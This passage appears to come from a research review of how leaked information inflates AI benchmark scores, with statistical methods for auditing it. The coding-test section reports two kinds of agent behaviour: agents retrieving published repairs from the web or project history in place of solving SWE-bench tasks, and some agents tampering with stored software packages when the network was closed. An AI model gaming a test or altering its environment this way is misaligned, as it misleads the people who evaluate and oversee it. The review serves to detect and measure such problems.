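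Blocking one site leaves copies on other sites. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower when the researchers limited search to pages from before each benchmark's release than when search was open. Later pages probably helped, although Perplexity's date filter relies on self-reported page dates. Retrieval rates also depend on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in this study.

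Wang and colleagues found that by 2026 Google's Gemini Deep Research had visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. The agent scored 99% with search and 97% without it, so all of its searching, including its visits to those pages, added only two percentage points.

Counting visits to suspicious pages is a poor measure of inflation. Using Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose full search record is open to inspection, Wang and colleagues separated questions where the search results merely listed a page connected with the benchmark from those where the agent retrieved the answer. On MedMCQA, its accuracy was 84% in the first group and 98% in the second, though this gap may overstate the effect of retrieving the answer because widely copied questions may be easier. When the results merely listed such a page,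 accuracy was higher on four of the six benchmarks and lower on the other two.

An agent restricted to reputable sources can still find leaked answers. Valyu, a commercial agent that appears to draw on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none on MedQA but had a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents and publishing the full search logs. Commercial agents usually show only a summary and a list of links, which makes leaks hard to find.

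### Project history and internet access in coding tests

Programmers keep a record of every change to a software project. If a SWE-bench agent's copy of the project includes the record of later changes, the repair is already in the test environment. The repair is usually on the public web as well.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reran SWE-bench Pro in 2026. Cursor removed the project's history before the agent started and restored it only for scoring. It also blocked the internet except for approved sites that supply software packages. At its maximum reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.8's score dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, dropped from 74.7% to 54.0%. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, lost less than one point.

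Cursor promotes its own benchmark, built from private code, so it has some interest in showing that public ones are unreliable. However, the largest drop in score it reported was for its own model.

Jain also had an AI model read the records of all 731 Opus 4.8 runs without knowing which had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the repair instead of working it out. Agents found the repair on the web in 57% of all runs and in the project's history in 9%.

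It is easy to overestimate the inflation from these figures. If 63% of the successes used a retrieved repair, those runs contributed about 55 of the 87.1 points. But closing the routes lowered the score by only 14.1 points, so the model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving a repair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a leading model copied the published solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. It still solved 237 of them (68%) when the code-hosting site GitHub was blocked.

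The sealed rerun measures inflation imperfectly. Blocking the internet also stops an agent from reading ordinary documentation, which a programmer could do. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. Jain notes that agents looked for the repair more often when told to keep working without stopping.

The drops also differ enough between models to change rankings. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, Opus 4.8 at its low setting led Opus 4.6 at its maximum setting by 3.2 points in the ordinary setup but trailed it by 1.7 points in the sealed one. The OpenAI models that Cursor tested lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points.

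SWE-bench's developers have since removed the later history from their images, the ready-made environments in which agents work, but Cursor's copies predated that fix. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports the same problem in another benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench. Even with the history removed, agents can still find later information on the web, which they did more often than using the history in Cursor's runs. The research group Epoch AI uses a stricter setup, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It deletes all history after the original bug report and allows no network access.

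Installed software can also reveal later information to the agent. One task concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program. The environment included a newer version of jq without the bug, so the agent couldn't reproduce it. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix. An auditor should check the dates of the installed tools as well as those of the project.

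Dan and colleagues go further than Cursor. During a run, the agent can connect only to the server that runs the model. Afterwards, the grader applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project and tests that copy. The fresh copy is needed because, with the network closed, some agents that could not download a fix tampered with stored software packages instead, and the original grader would not have detected this.

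Dan and colleagues also fixed or removed 480 faulty tasks. On the 642 that remained, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% in the sealed environment. A model can therefore score well under sealed conditions, but sealing cannot keep out repairs that it memorised in training.

### Memory built from later use

The search memory that Zhou and colleagues tested stores each query with the top 50 documents it returned. When a new query arrives, the system finds up to 32 similar stored queries and moves their documents up the ranking. If a tester builds this memory from the complete log, a query from March can benefit from queries made in April.

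Zhou and colleagues check for this by looking at the memory entries that the system actually used:

violation rate = entries from after the query ÷ all entries used

A test is valid only if none of the memory entries the system uses come from later queries. With memory limited to earlier queries, the share of later entries was zero in all 24,000 test runs. With the full log, it averaged between 50.1% and 54.0%. The auditor needs to check this share as well as the score because a system can use information that did not exist at the time and still get the same score, or even a lower one.

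The researchers included a positive control, a case with known leakage that the audit should detect. They prepared the memory from the whole log in advance, as a careless tester might, and the check rejected it. The control's results also exactly matched those of the deliberately leaky condition.

Because this memory made searches worse overall, Zhou and colleagues also simulated a more useful one, in which the system learned which documents had been relevant to past queries. When limited to earlier queries, this memory raised recall by 4.65 to 18.96 percentage points compared with no memory. Using the full log, which included later queries, added another 4.11 to 9.58 points. The simulation assumed perfect user feedback, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a tester could overrate a good feature as well as fail to reject a bad one. On a separate set of technical queries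 in their real order, the original type of memory gained 2.72 points from later entries.

Even a little look-ahead can inflate results. When queries on the same subject arrived close together, access to just the next ten queries raised recall by 0.65 to 1.36 points.

An auditor can fix the leak by rebuilding the memory for each test query from a dated log, using only entries from before the query, and then running the search again. Deleting the affected queries after scoring would change which queries the test covers. The auditor can't judge a memory by its build date alone, because a memory built yesterday is valid if every entry in it is old enough, and one built before the test may already contain entries from after the query. If a commercial service does not disclose the dates of its entries, an auditor can't certify its memory. Switching the memory off avoids the leak, but then the auditor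 is testing a different system.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

If a model's training cutoff is later than the as-of date, it may have learned the outcome in training. The simplest countermeasure is to tell it not to use later information. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction in *ExAnte* on three models that are now old. They asked for share prices a year after the as-of date, the exact dates of unpredictable events after it, and lists of notable research papers published before it. For prices and events, they first checked that the model had learned the later fact, since otherwise it could not leak it.

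The table shows the share of answers that used later information, first when the prompt only stated the as-of date and then when it also told the model to ignore anything later. The event figures are for events one week after the as-of date.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 87% → 7% | 87% → 44% | 36% → 6% |
| Dates of events | 67% → 38% | 60% → 27% | 97% → 98% |
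| Research papers | 82% → 86% | 66% → 81% | 78% → 77% |

The instruction worked quite well for share prices, did nothing for Gemini on events and mostly failed on research papers. Even GPT-4o's improvement on prices is doubtful. Liu and colleagues counted a forecast as leaked if it came within 3% of the real price, so a model could lower its leak count by forecasting badly. With the instruction, the average distance between GPT-4o's forecasts and those of human analysts rose from 72 to 491.

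Asking the model to check its own answer and try again often worked better, but at least 38% of the papers each model listed were still too recent. Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably, but an auditor would have to measure that for each model and task. Using a model whose training ended before the as-of date is much safer.

Checking the final answer for later facts may also miss how those facts influenced the research. An agent that remembers which of two companies did well could investigate that company first and still cite only old documents. Ye (2026), in *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents*, looked for this in 48 tasks in which the agent used company filings from before the as-of date to predict which of two companies would have higher revenue growth. Ye first asked the models for the later revenue figures. A Qwen model got within 5% of the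 right figure in 49% of attempts and a DeepSeek model in 84%.

Ye then ran each task twice, with the real company names and with the names replaced. Ye had predicted in advance that real names would draw the agent's searches toward the company whose future revenue it remembered better. Neither model did this. Qwen showed no clear shift in the 28 tasks where it remembered one company better than the other. In 20 such tasks, DeepSeek shifted its searches away from the better-remembered company on all four of Ye's measures.

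One possible explanation is that DeepSeek searches less for information it already has. Ye tested this by putting one company's future revenue into the prompt. The searches moved only slightly away from that company, by amounts that could be chance, so the explanation remains open. Ye also compared the agents' final choices in runs that supplied one company's figure with those in runs that supplied the other's. The choice moved toward the company with the supplied figure in 17 tasks, away from it in four, and stayed the same in 27. Future facts can therefore affect an answer without drawing searches toward the company concerned.

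Replacing the names was also a weaker control than it looks. When Ye showed the models excerpts from the anonymised filings and asked which company each came from, Qwen answered correctly in 65.6% of cases and DeepSeek in 79.2%. An auditor who hides names to stop a model from using its memory should run the same check before trusting the result.

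## Why a score drop after the training cutoff does not settle the question

If a model may have learned some of the answers in training, the usual check is to compare its scores on items dated before and after its training cutoff:

gap = average score before the cutoff − average score after it

A model's score can drop on benchmark items published after its training cutoff for reasons other than contamination, and a contaminated model may show no drop. Researchers often conclude from a clear drop that the model had memorised some of the earlier items, since the later ones should not be in its training data. This check is popular because it needs only dated items and a cutoff date, with no access to the training data.

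### Early use on coding and mathematics problems

In March 2023 Horace He posted on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest pre-2021 problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, investigated the same pattern with many more problems. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which both had a stated cutoff of September 2021, on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before that date and 1,378 from after it. They also tested both models on 765 earlier and 72 later problems from Project Euler, a site with mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. Neither model solved any of the later Project Euler problems.

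Roberts and colleagues then looked for a more specific sign of memorisation. A model that has memorised solutions should do best on problems that people have copied widely, so they counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. They then estimated how this count related to the model's success on problems of the same difficulty rating, using an odds ratio, where 1 means no relation. For GPT-4 on the earlier Codeforces problems, the ratio was 1.045, so each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count went with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test case. On the later problems it was 1.000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.986 to 1.014. The earlier Project Euler problems had a ratio of 1.478, but the later ones can't be used for comparison because GPT-4 solved none of them.

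A score drop is better evidence of contamination when the link between success and online copies of the problems also breaks after the cutoff. Harder problems would lower the later scores but would not obviously break that link. Roberts and colleagues still could not rule out a hidden factor that affected both success and the presence of online copies. They also found that difficulty ratings predicted success less strongly after the cutoff, and could not fully explain why.

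Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) used the check on several newer models in *LiveCodeBench*. A DeepSeek coding model did much worse on LeetCode problems from September 2023, the month it was released, onwards. GPT-4o did worse on problems from November 2023 onwards, around its cutoff. They concluded that both models had probably trained on earlier problems.

### A drop without any leak

To see how often the check gives a false alarm, Zhang and Stadie ran it on questions whose answers the models should not have been able to memorise. They took prediction-market and forecasting-site questions from the ForecastBench archive and tested each of five models only on those resolved at least 30 days after its stated training cutoff, which left between 332 and 767 questions per model. They then split each model's questions at the median resolution date and compared the earlier half with the later half.

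They scored each forecast by how much it improved on the crowd's:

score = (crowd forecast − outcome)² − (model forecast − outcome)²

For example, if the crowd gave an event a 60% chance, the model gave it 80% and the event happened, the model's score is 0.4² − 0.2² = 0.12. A positive gap means the model did better on the earlier questions, which an auditor would normally read as a sign of leakage.

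| Model | Stated cutoff | Significant gap? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | Yes |
| MiniMax-M3 | January 2026 | No |

The four significant gaps ranged from 0.044 to 0.061, and MiniMax-M3's was 0.017. Each significant gap is more than twice the difference between superforecasters and the best AI systems on ForecastBench.

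Zhang and Stadie attribute the false alarms to recency. If a model's training ended in December, its training data can cover an election campaign or a court case up to that month. This helps the model with a question that resolves in January, but much less with one that resolves in June. The crowd can follow the news in the meantime, so the model's disadvantage grows every month.

If recency is the cause, the gap should shrink when the questions cover a shorter period. Zhang and Stadie tested this by giving all five models the same questions, all settled in March 2026 or later. The gaps fell to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. These results are consistent with recency being the cause, but the confidence intervals extended about 0.05 on either side, so they do not exclude fairly large gaps.

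Zhang and Stadie also take this result as evidence that the stated cutoffs are reliable, which is a weaker inference. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 on some data from January 2026, a month after its stated cutoff, the leaked questions would be too old for the shared set, and the gap would shrink just as it did. Such overruns happen, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, but they could explain all four gaps only if they had occurred at OpenAI, Google and Moonshot (the developer of Kimi).

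Other research suggests that models get worse on newer questions even without a leak. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, tested eight models on their news-based dataset, Daily Oracle. Between the start of 2020 and the end of 2024, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on yes-or-no questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on four-option questions. For several models the decline began before the cutoff, perhaps because the training data contained fewer articles about the most recent events. This makes it hard to identify a distinct drop at the cutoff.

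Dai and colleagues then gave the models the article on which each question was based. Accuracy rose, reaching about 90% at its highest, but for most models it still declined over time. Memorised outcomes can hardly explain this decline, because the answer was in the article. The researchers think the models' knowledge of the world and of current language had become outdated, which made even a news story harder for them to interpret.

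Refusals can also produce a drop. Dai and colleagues told the models to give a definite answer, but some still replied that they could not predict the future, and these replies counted as wrong. Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 2024 was 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that refuses more often after its cutoff will appear to have memorised the earlier answers, so auditors should report refusals separately.

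The later items may also just be harder. *LeetCodeDataset* (2025) gives month-by-month results on 256 programming problems released after 1 July 2024. The scores of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Max rose and fell in similar ways, which the team attributes mainly to changes in difficulty. An auditor who had tested only one of these models could have mistaken a run of hard problems for an effect of the model's training cutoff.

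### Contamination without a drop

The absence of a drop does not show that a model is clean either. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) showed that the result can depend on how researchers turn the same source material into questions. They collected mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025 on arXiv, a public site for research papers. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to write questions from theorems in the papers. Each question had a single correct answer and took at least five steps to solve. People then checked the questions and kept 1,643.

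The team tested eight models in both fields, which gave 16 before-and-after comparisons. Scores were higher after the cutoff in 14 of them, and the mean change was +2.19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78). The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 results as independent although all eight models answered the same questions, but scores did not generally drop after the cutoff.

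For 400 of the papers, the researchers also made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing five important terms from each abstract. Three of the eight models answered these questions. The table shows how much their scores changed after the cutoff, in percentage points.

| Model | Model-written, physics | Model-written, mathematics | Fill-in-the-blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +3.7 | +1.6 | −0.7 |
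| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +5.1 | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +2.5 | +4.1 | −1.5 |

The fill-in-the-blank drops were small, and o4-mini's could easily be chance. The drops were larger, between 3.5 and 5.3 points, for three other models on abstracts from RealMath, an earlier set of questions based on mathematics papers. For the figures above, an AI judge decided whether each answer matched the missing term, but the researchers also used two automatic measures of word overlap. Across both sets of papers and all three scoring methods, scores dropped in 17 of the 18 comparisons.

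Zhang and colleagues think that the rewriting made the material unrecognisable to the models, even if they had trained on the papers. But the two kinds of question also test different abilities. A model can fill in a blank by remembering a sentence, while remembering an abstract may be little help with a five-step calculation. If it doesn't help, the model's score is not inflated even though it has seen the source. The absence of a drop would then mislead an auditor checking what was in the training data, but not one checking whether the score is too high.

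The rise in scores after the cutoff is also hard to interpret. The team suggests that the growing number of papers on arXiv may include more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier. Easier questions could hide a drop that occurs because the model can no longer rely on memorized answers.

The team also had o4-mini rewrite 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark with a known score drop. The rewrites changed the names, settings and test values but kept the method of solution the same. For example, a problem about matching round brackets became one about square brackets. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the later problems in their original form, but showed no clear drop on the rewritten versions.

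This result suggests that the models had memorised the original wording, but an auditor would need to know which scores changed. If rewriting lowered the scores on old problems, the original scores probably relied on memory. If it raised the scores on new problems, the rewritten versions may just have been easier to understand. The experiment also covered only two models, both now old.

The drop sometimes remained after the questions were reworded. On multiple-choice questions about events listed in Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 7.59 points after the cutoff with the original wording and by 4.99 points with the new wording. For GPT-4, a drop of 1.04 points became a rise of 2.81. The reworded questions covered the same events and had the same answer options, so a model could still use information about those events from its training.

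None of these experiments could confirm that the models had seen the source material, because the models' developers do not publish the training data. The researchers therefore used OLMo 2, whose training data are public, and chose 40 papers they knew were in that data. For each paper they wrote one question of each kind. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's answer would change if one document were given slightly more weight in training, to rank a sample of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by their influence on each answer.

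| Rank of the source paper | Fill-in-the-blank | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential document | 31 of 40 (77.5%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| Among the three most influential | 40 of 40 (100%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

Even the lower figures are far above chance, since a random ranking would put the right paper first only once in 10,000 attempts. The model-written questions weakened the connection to the source but did not remove it. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because a fill-in-the-blank question mostly copies the abstract and would therefore resemble the source. The experiment also measured which documents influenced an answer, not whether they made it more accurate. Zhang and colleagues state that the absence of a drop does not rule out contamination.

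Researchers still use the check to argue that a benchmark is clean. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, reports that 14 of 15 models did at least as well on items whose sources were newer than their cutoffs, and concludes that contamination seems unlikely to explain the scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.5% on the newer items and 59.6% on the older ones, while GPT-5.2 scored 72.6% and 51.0%. The team calls the check directional because the samples of newer items are small, with only three for GPT-5.4. Models also have no obvious reason to do 17 or 22 points better on material they haven't seen, so the newer items were probably easier, and a difference that large could hide several points of inflation on the older ones.

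### What scores alone can establish

Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone, however many an auditor collects, are not enough to determine how much leakage inflated a score. The auditor also needs outside information or assumptions.

Their argument uses loss, where lower is better, so a drop in performance appears as a rise in loss. Let m be the model's average Brier score on questions from before the cutoff. Let m₀ be its honest loss, the score it would have had on the same questions using only legitimate information. The inflation B is the difference:

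B = m₀ − m

The auditor can measure m but not m₀. After the cutoff there is no leakage, so the observed loss is the honest loss. But this doesn't tell the auditor what the honest loss was before the cutoff, because the model's legitimate knowledge may have been better or worse for that period. The theorem assumes only that leaks do not increase the average loss, so m₀ is at least m. A Brier score also can't exceed 1. Therefore:

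0 ≤ B ≤ 1 − m

Every value in this range is consistent with the same scores. Adding questions makes the estimate of m more precise but does not narrow the range.

Suppose a model's average loss is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. The usual check would put the inflation at 0.05, the difference between the two. The table shows other possibilities.

| Honest loss before the cutoff | What would have to be true | Inflation |
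|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | The model's legitimate knowledge was better for the earlier period | 0 |
| 0.20 | Without leaks, the model would have done equally well in both periods | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | The earlier questions were harder for the model | 0.15 |
| 1.00 | Without leaks, the model would have been certain and wrong every time | 0.85 |

The last case is absurd as a description of a real model, but the scores do not exclude it. An auditor could reasonably assume that an uncontaminated model would have done no worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which has a loss of 0.25. That would reduce the maximum inflation to 0.10, but the auditor still could not tell whether the true figure was zero, 0.05 or 0.10.

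The same reasoning applies when there is no drop. If the loss is 0.20 in both periods, the inflation could be zero. It could also be 0.05, if the earlier questions were harder and the loss on them would have been 0.25 without inflation. Adjusting for difficulty, for example with the crowd's forecasts, doesn't remove the problem, because two questions can be equally hard for the crowd while the model's training data contains much more about one of them.

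The result holds for any score with a fixed minimum and maximum, not just forecasting scores. If a model solves 70% of coding problems from before its cutoff, its scores alone show only that the inflation is between 0 and 70 percentage points.

The theorem allows the honest loss to change over time in almost any way, which makes its result less surprising. In practice, auditors often know more about how that loss changes. A model's legitimate knowledge probably becomes outdated gradually, so recency doesn't easily explain a sudden drop exactly at the cutoff. Comparing the model with another can also help separate harder questions from leaked ones. Auditors need outside information of this kind to estimate the inflation.

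### What the check is still good for

Comparing scores before and after the cutoff is an easy way to decide which results need a closer look. The comparison is more informative when the auditor tests several models with different cutoffs. If all the models get worse in the same month, the questions probably became harder, but if each gets worse at its own cutoff, memorization is a more likely explanation.

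Zhang and Stadie found the second pattern on LiveCodeBench. They compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with newer models whose training cutoffs came after all the problems were released, so that changes in difficulty would affect both groups. They tested six dates for a drop relative to the newer models. GPT-4o had a significant drop only at October 2023, of 9.0 percentage points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only at April 2024, of 9.5 points. Each date was the model's own cutoff. This supports the original suspicion that these scores were contaminated, at least for GPT-4o, which Jain and colleagues had also flagged.

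Memorization is easiest to detect with questions copied word for word from public sources, so an auditor looking for exposure should include some. The auditor can then reword those questions to test whether the model's success depends on the original wording.

When the cause of a drop remains unclear, the auditor can still report the score on the later items alone.

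## Measuring how much a score is inflated

Because scores alone can't show how much leakage inflated them, Zhang and Stadie propose two methods that use outside information. One looks for a sudden jump in error at the date of the training cutoff. The other compares the model with a clean control, a model that cannot have seen the answers in the period tested.

### A jump in error at the cutoff

The first method, which economists call regression discontinuity, relies on the benefit from recency fading gradually, while the benefit from memorised outcomes should stop at the cutoff.

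The auditor sorts the questions by the date on which events settled them. One trend line describes the losses before the cutoff and another the losses after it. The estimate is the gap between the two lines at the cutoff:

jump = loss just after the cutoff − loss just before it

Suppose the loss rises by 0.005 a month both before and after the cutoff. At the cutoff, the line fitted to earlier questions reaches 0.16, and the line fitted to later questions starts at 0.19. The steady rise could come from recency or from harder questions, so the auditor ignores it and takes the jump of 0.03 as the estimated inflation on questions settled just before the cutoff.

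This calculation assumes that the loss would have changed smoothly through the cutoff if nothing had leaked. The assumption would fail if, for example, the benchmark started using harder questions that month. To check, the auditor repeats the calculation at dates when no training ended, where there should be no jump. The auditor also tries including questions from more or fewer days, and moves the cutoff by a month or two because developers' dates are approximate.

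The jump can understate leakage for older events. When training ends, people have written less about last week's events than about last year's, so the model may have memorised fewer of the most recent outcomes. Some questions are also practically decided before the cutoff, such as who will win an election with one-sided polls. The model can legitimately get these right even if the vote comes after the cutoff, which makes the jump smaller.

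To estimate inflation over the whole benchmark, the auditor would have to project the honest loss backwards from the period after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried this on the coding problems in LiveCodeBench. For one version of GPT-4o, the correction ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 percentage points, depending on which curve they fitted and how long a period they used, so they reported only the jump.

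### The change in a clean control

The second method, which economists call difference-in-differences, can give a figure for all the questions from before the cutoff:

inflation = change in the target's loss − change in the control's loss

| Model | Loss before the target's cutoff | Loss after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.15 | 0.21 | +0.06 |
| Clean control | 0.18 | 0.22 | +0.04 |

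In this invented example, the control has memorised none of the answers, so its loss must have risen by 0.04 because of outdated knowledge or harder questions. If the target's loss would also have risen by 0.04 without leaks, the remaining 0.02 of its 0.06 rise is inflation. The auditor adds this 0.02 to the target's measured loss on the earlier questions, raising it from 0.15 to 0.17. The target still beats the control on those questions, but by 0.01 instead of 0.03. For a score where higher is better, such as accuracy, the auditor subtracts the inflation instead.

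The control can be better or worse than the target overall, because the formula uses only the changes in their losses. But the estimate is valid only if the two models' losses would change by the same amount without leaks, and if both models are tested on a comparable mix of questions on each side of the cutoff.

A weak control can make a score look more inflated than it is. Suppose the auditor uses a much older model whose loss goes from 0.24 to 0.25. Its loss rises only slightly because it had little knowledge of recent events to begin with. The estimated inflation is now 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05, although the target's scores haven't changed.

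Zhang and Stadie got different estimates of inflation for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, depending on which model they used as the control. The estimate was 0.020 with GPT-5 and 0.055 with GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose training ended in 2021. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, so the comparison is only an illustration. On LiveCodeBench, using an old version of GPT-4 as the control gave estimates of 14.5 to 16.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, but the old version was not a suitable control because its scores over time did not follow GPT-4o's closely enough.

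The opposite mismatch hides leakage. If the control's knowledge goes out of date faster than the target's, the auditor subtracts too much.

The best check on a control model is to compare it with the audited model on questions that neither could have seen, where their losses should move in parallel. The auditor can also try false cutoff dates and a second control. Choosing the control before calculating any inflation removes the temptation to pick a convenient one. Zhang and Stadie chose GPT-5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro this way, because GPT-5's scores on clean questions were closer to the Qwen model's.

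The method was applied to five models that had all scored higher on questions from before July 2025 than on later ones, by 0.006 to 0.060. After GPT-5's change in score was subtracted, the estimates of inflation ranged from −0.034 to +0.020, and none was significantly positive. Two were significantly negative, probably because the subtraction overcorrected.

GPT-5 also failed the check that its scores move in parallel with the Qwen model's. On questions that neither model could have seen, the Qwen model's score fell relative to GPT-5's by about 0.015 a month. A trend like that makes inflation look larger, so it doesn't explain why the audit found none.

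The choice of July 2025 is a bigger problem. The Qwen model's documented cutoff is given only as "2026", so its training data probably covers events before and after July 2025. If leaks raised scores equally in both periods, the method would miss them.

### Probing with paraphrases

Zhang and Stadie also describe a test that can detect leakage but can't measure inflation. The auditor asks each question in several different wordings and averages the forecasts. If a model partly recalls the outcomes, its forecasts will move toward them but not far enough, so its high forecasts will tend to be too low and its low forecasts too high. The test checks for this pattern by calculating the covariance between the forecast and the error (the outcome minus the forecast).

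The covariance is zero if the model recalls nothing, but also if it recalls every answer perfectly, because then no error remains. Partial recall raises the covariance, but overconfidence lowers it and can make it negative, so the auditor first has to correct the forecasts using clean questions. When Zhang and Stadie tried the test on real forecasting questions, the result was significant with one standard correction but not with another. They had decided in advance that the two had to agree, so they treated the result as only suggestive.

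### Why partial recall is enough

A model doesn't have to remember an answer clearly to benefit from a leak. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls the forecast some fraction w of the way from the honest forecast to the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

With w = 0 the model recalls nothing, and with w = 1 it gives the outcome itself. The pull shrinks the distance between the forecast and the outcome to (1 − w) times what it was. The Brier score squares that distance, so if the honest forecast would have scored b₀, the leaked one scores (1 − w)²b₀. The saving is the difference:

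saving = b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀w(2 − w)

Suppose that, without a leak, a model would have given a 0.4 chance to an event that happened. Its Brier score would have been 0.6² = 0.36. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth (w = 0.5), the forecast becomes 0.7 and the score falls to 0.3² = 0.09. That reduction of 0.27 is 75% of the 0.36 reduction that perfect recall of the answer would give. Moving the forecast 30% of the way (w = 0.3) gives 51% of the full reduction.

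The reduction in score also depends on b₀, which is large when the forecast would have been badly wrong without the leak. If the model would have given a 0.9 chance to an event that happened, b₀ is 0.01, and perfect recall can't reduce the score by more than that. Leaks therefore inflate results most on questions with surprising answers, and two benchmarks with the same share of leaked questions can have very different amounts of inflation.

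The formula assumes that leaks never mislead the model, and it applies only to the Brier score. For a coding problem that the model would solve with probability p₀, a leak that supplies the solution with probability w raises the success rate by w(1 − p₀). Halving w therefore leaves only half the gain, though the gain is still largest on problems the model would otherwise be most likely to fail.

### Planting leaks on purpose

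Nobody knows the true inflation in a commercial model's score, so Zhang and Stadie created a case where they knew it. They trained two copies of an open Qwen3.5 model on about 95 million tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary text, mixed with invented news-style documents about forecasting questions. One copy read documents that gave the outcomes, and the other read the same documents with the outcomes removed, so both learned about the topics.

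The experiment covered 988 questions that the original model couldn't answer confidently and correctly. The researchers randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents and treated April 2026 as the training cutoff. They checked the documents with a separate model, which had to get the answer from the leaked version and fail to get it from the cleaned one.

On questions with no documents, the two copies' average Brier scores differed by −0.003, which could easily be due to chance. One document improved the leaked copy's score by about 0.01 compared with the clean copy's, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063.

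Inflation also varied with difficulty, as the formula predicts. With 64 documents, it was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. To test the formula fairly, the researchers estimated w from how far the forecasts had moved, not from the scores the formula was meant to predict. The formula's predictions fell within the margin of error in seven of ten groups. They were too high for the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had read.

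They then measured the jump at April 2026, as an auditor who knew nothing about the documents would. On questions settled within 90 days of the cutoff, the jump was 0.052 in the leaked copy and 0.012 in the clean copy. The leaked copy had no significant jump at a false cutoff 120 days earlier. The method found the leak at the right date, but the true inflation on the 988 questions averaged only 0.024.

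Much of the excess was a side effect of planting outcomes that were 83% "no", which biased the leaked copy toward "no" in general. Its probabilities for "yes" were about nine percentage points lower than the clean copy's, even on questions with no documents. This bias did little harm before the cutoff, when fewer than one in five correct answers were "yes". After the cutoff, more than a third were "yes", and the bias worsened the average Brier score by 0.028.

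The jump combines the benefit of memorised answers before the cutoff with any change the leak causes in other forecasts, so Zhang and Stadie call it a "footprint" of contamination. An auditor who corrected the leaked copy's score by the full 0.052 would remove about twice what the leak had added.

The side effect is probably smaller in ordinary training, where leaked outcomes are more varied and make up less of the data. The experiment also used only one base model and added the leaks after the model's main training.

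For evidence from pretraining, Zhang and Stadie reanalysed results from *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built to study memorisation. Its creators trained pairs of models from scratch and added test questions with their answers to the training data of one model in each pair. Each question appeared 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The table shows how much this raised the accuracy of the largest model, which has about 8 billion parameters, on four standard tests.

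| Copies of each item | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 20.7 |
| 64 | 38.0 |
| 256 | 40.3 |

The smaller gains are less certain. The clean model's accuracy varied by up to 5.1 points between groups of items, so some groups may have been slightly easier. The gain from a given number of copies also depends on the model and how much other text it was trained on. A smaller model trained on the same amount of text needed many copies to gain much, and the large model gained more from a few copies when it was trained on less other text. These tests have no dates, so they can't show whether an auditor could separate leakage from recency.

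### Results for models in use

Zhang and Stadie looked for jumps at the cutoffs of four widely used models, using 1,646 settled questions from ForecastBench. They compared each model with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose training ran until January 2026. These two may have memorised some answers themselves, so they aren't clean controls for the whole period. They can still be used to measure a jump, because their own knowledge shouldn't change suddenly at the other models' cutoffs.

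| Model | Stated cutoff | Jump in Brier score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 |

None of the jumps is significant, although small leaks could have escaped detection.

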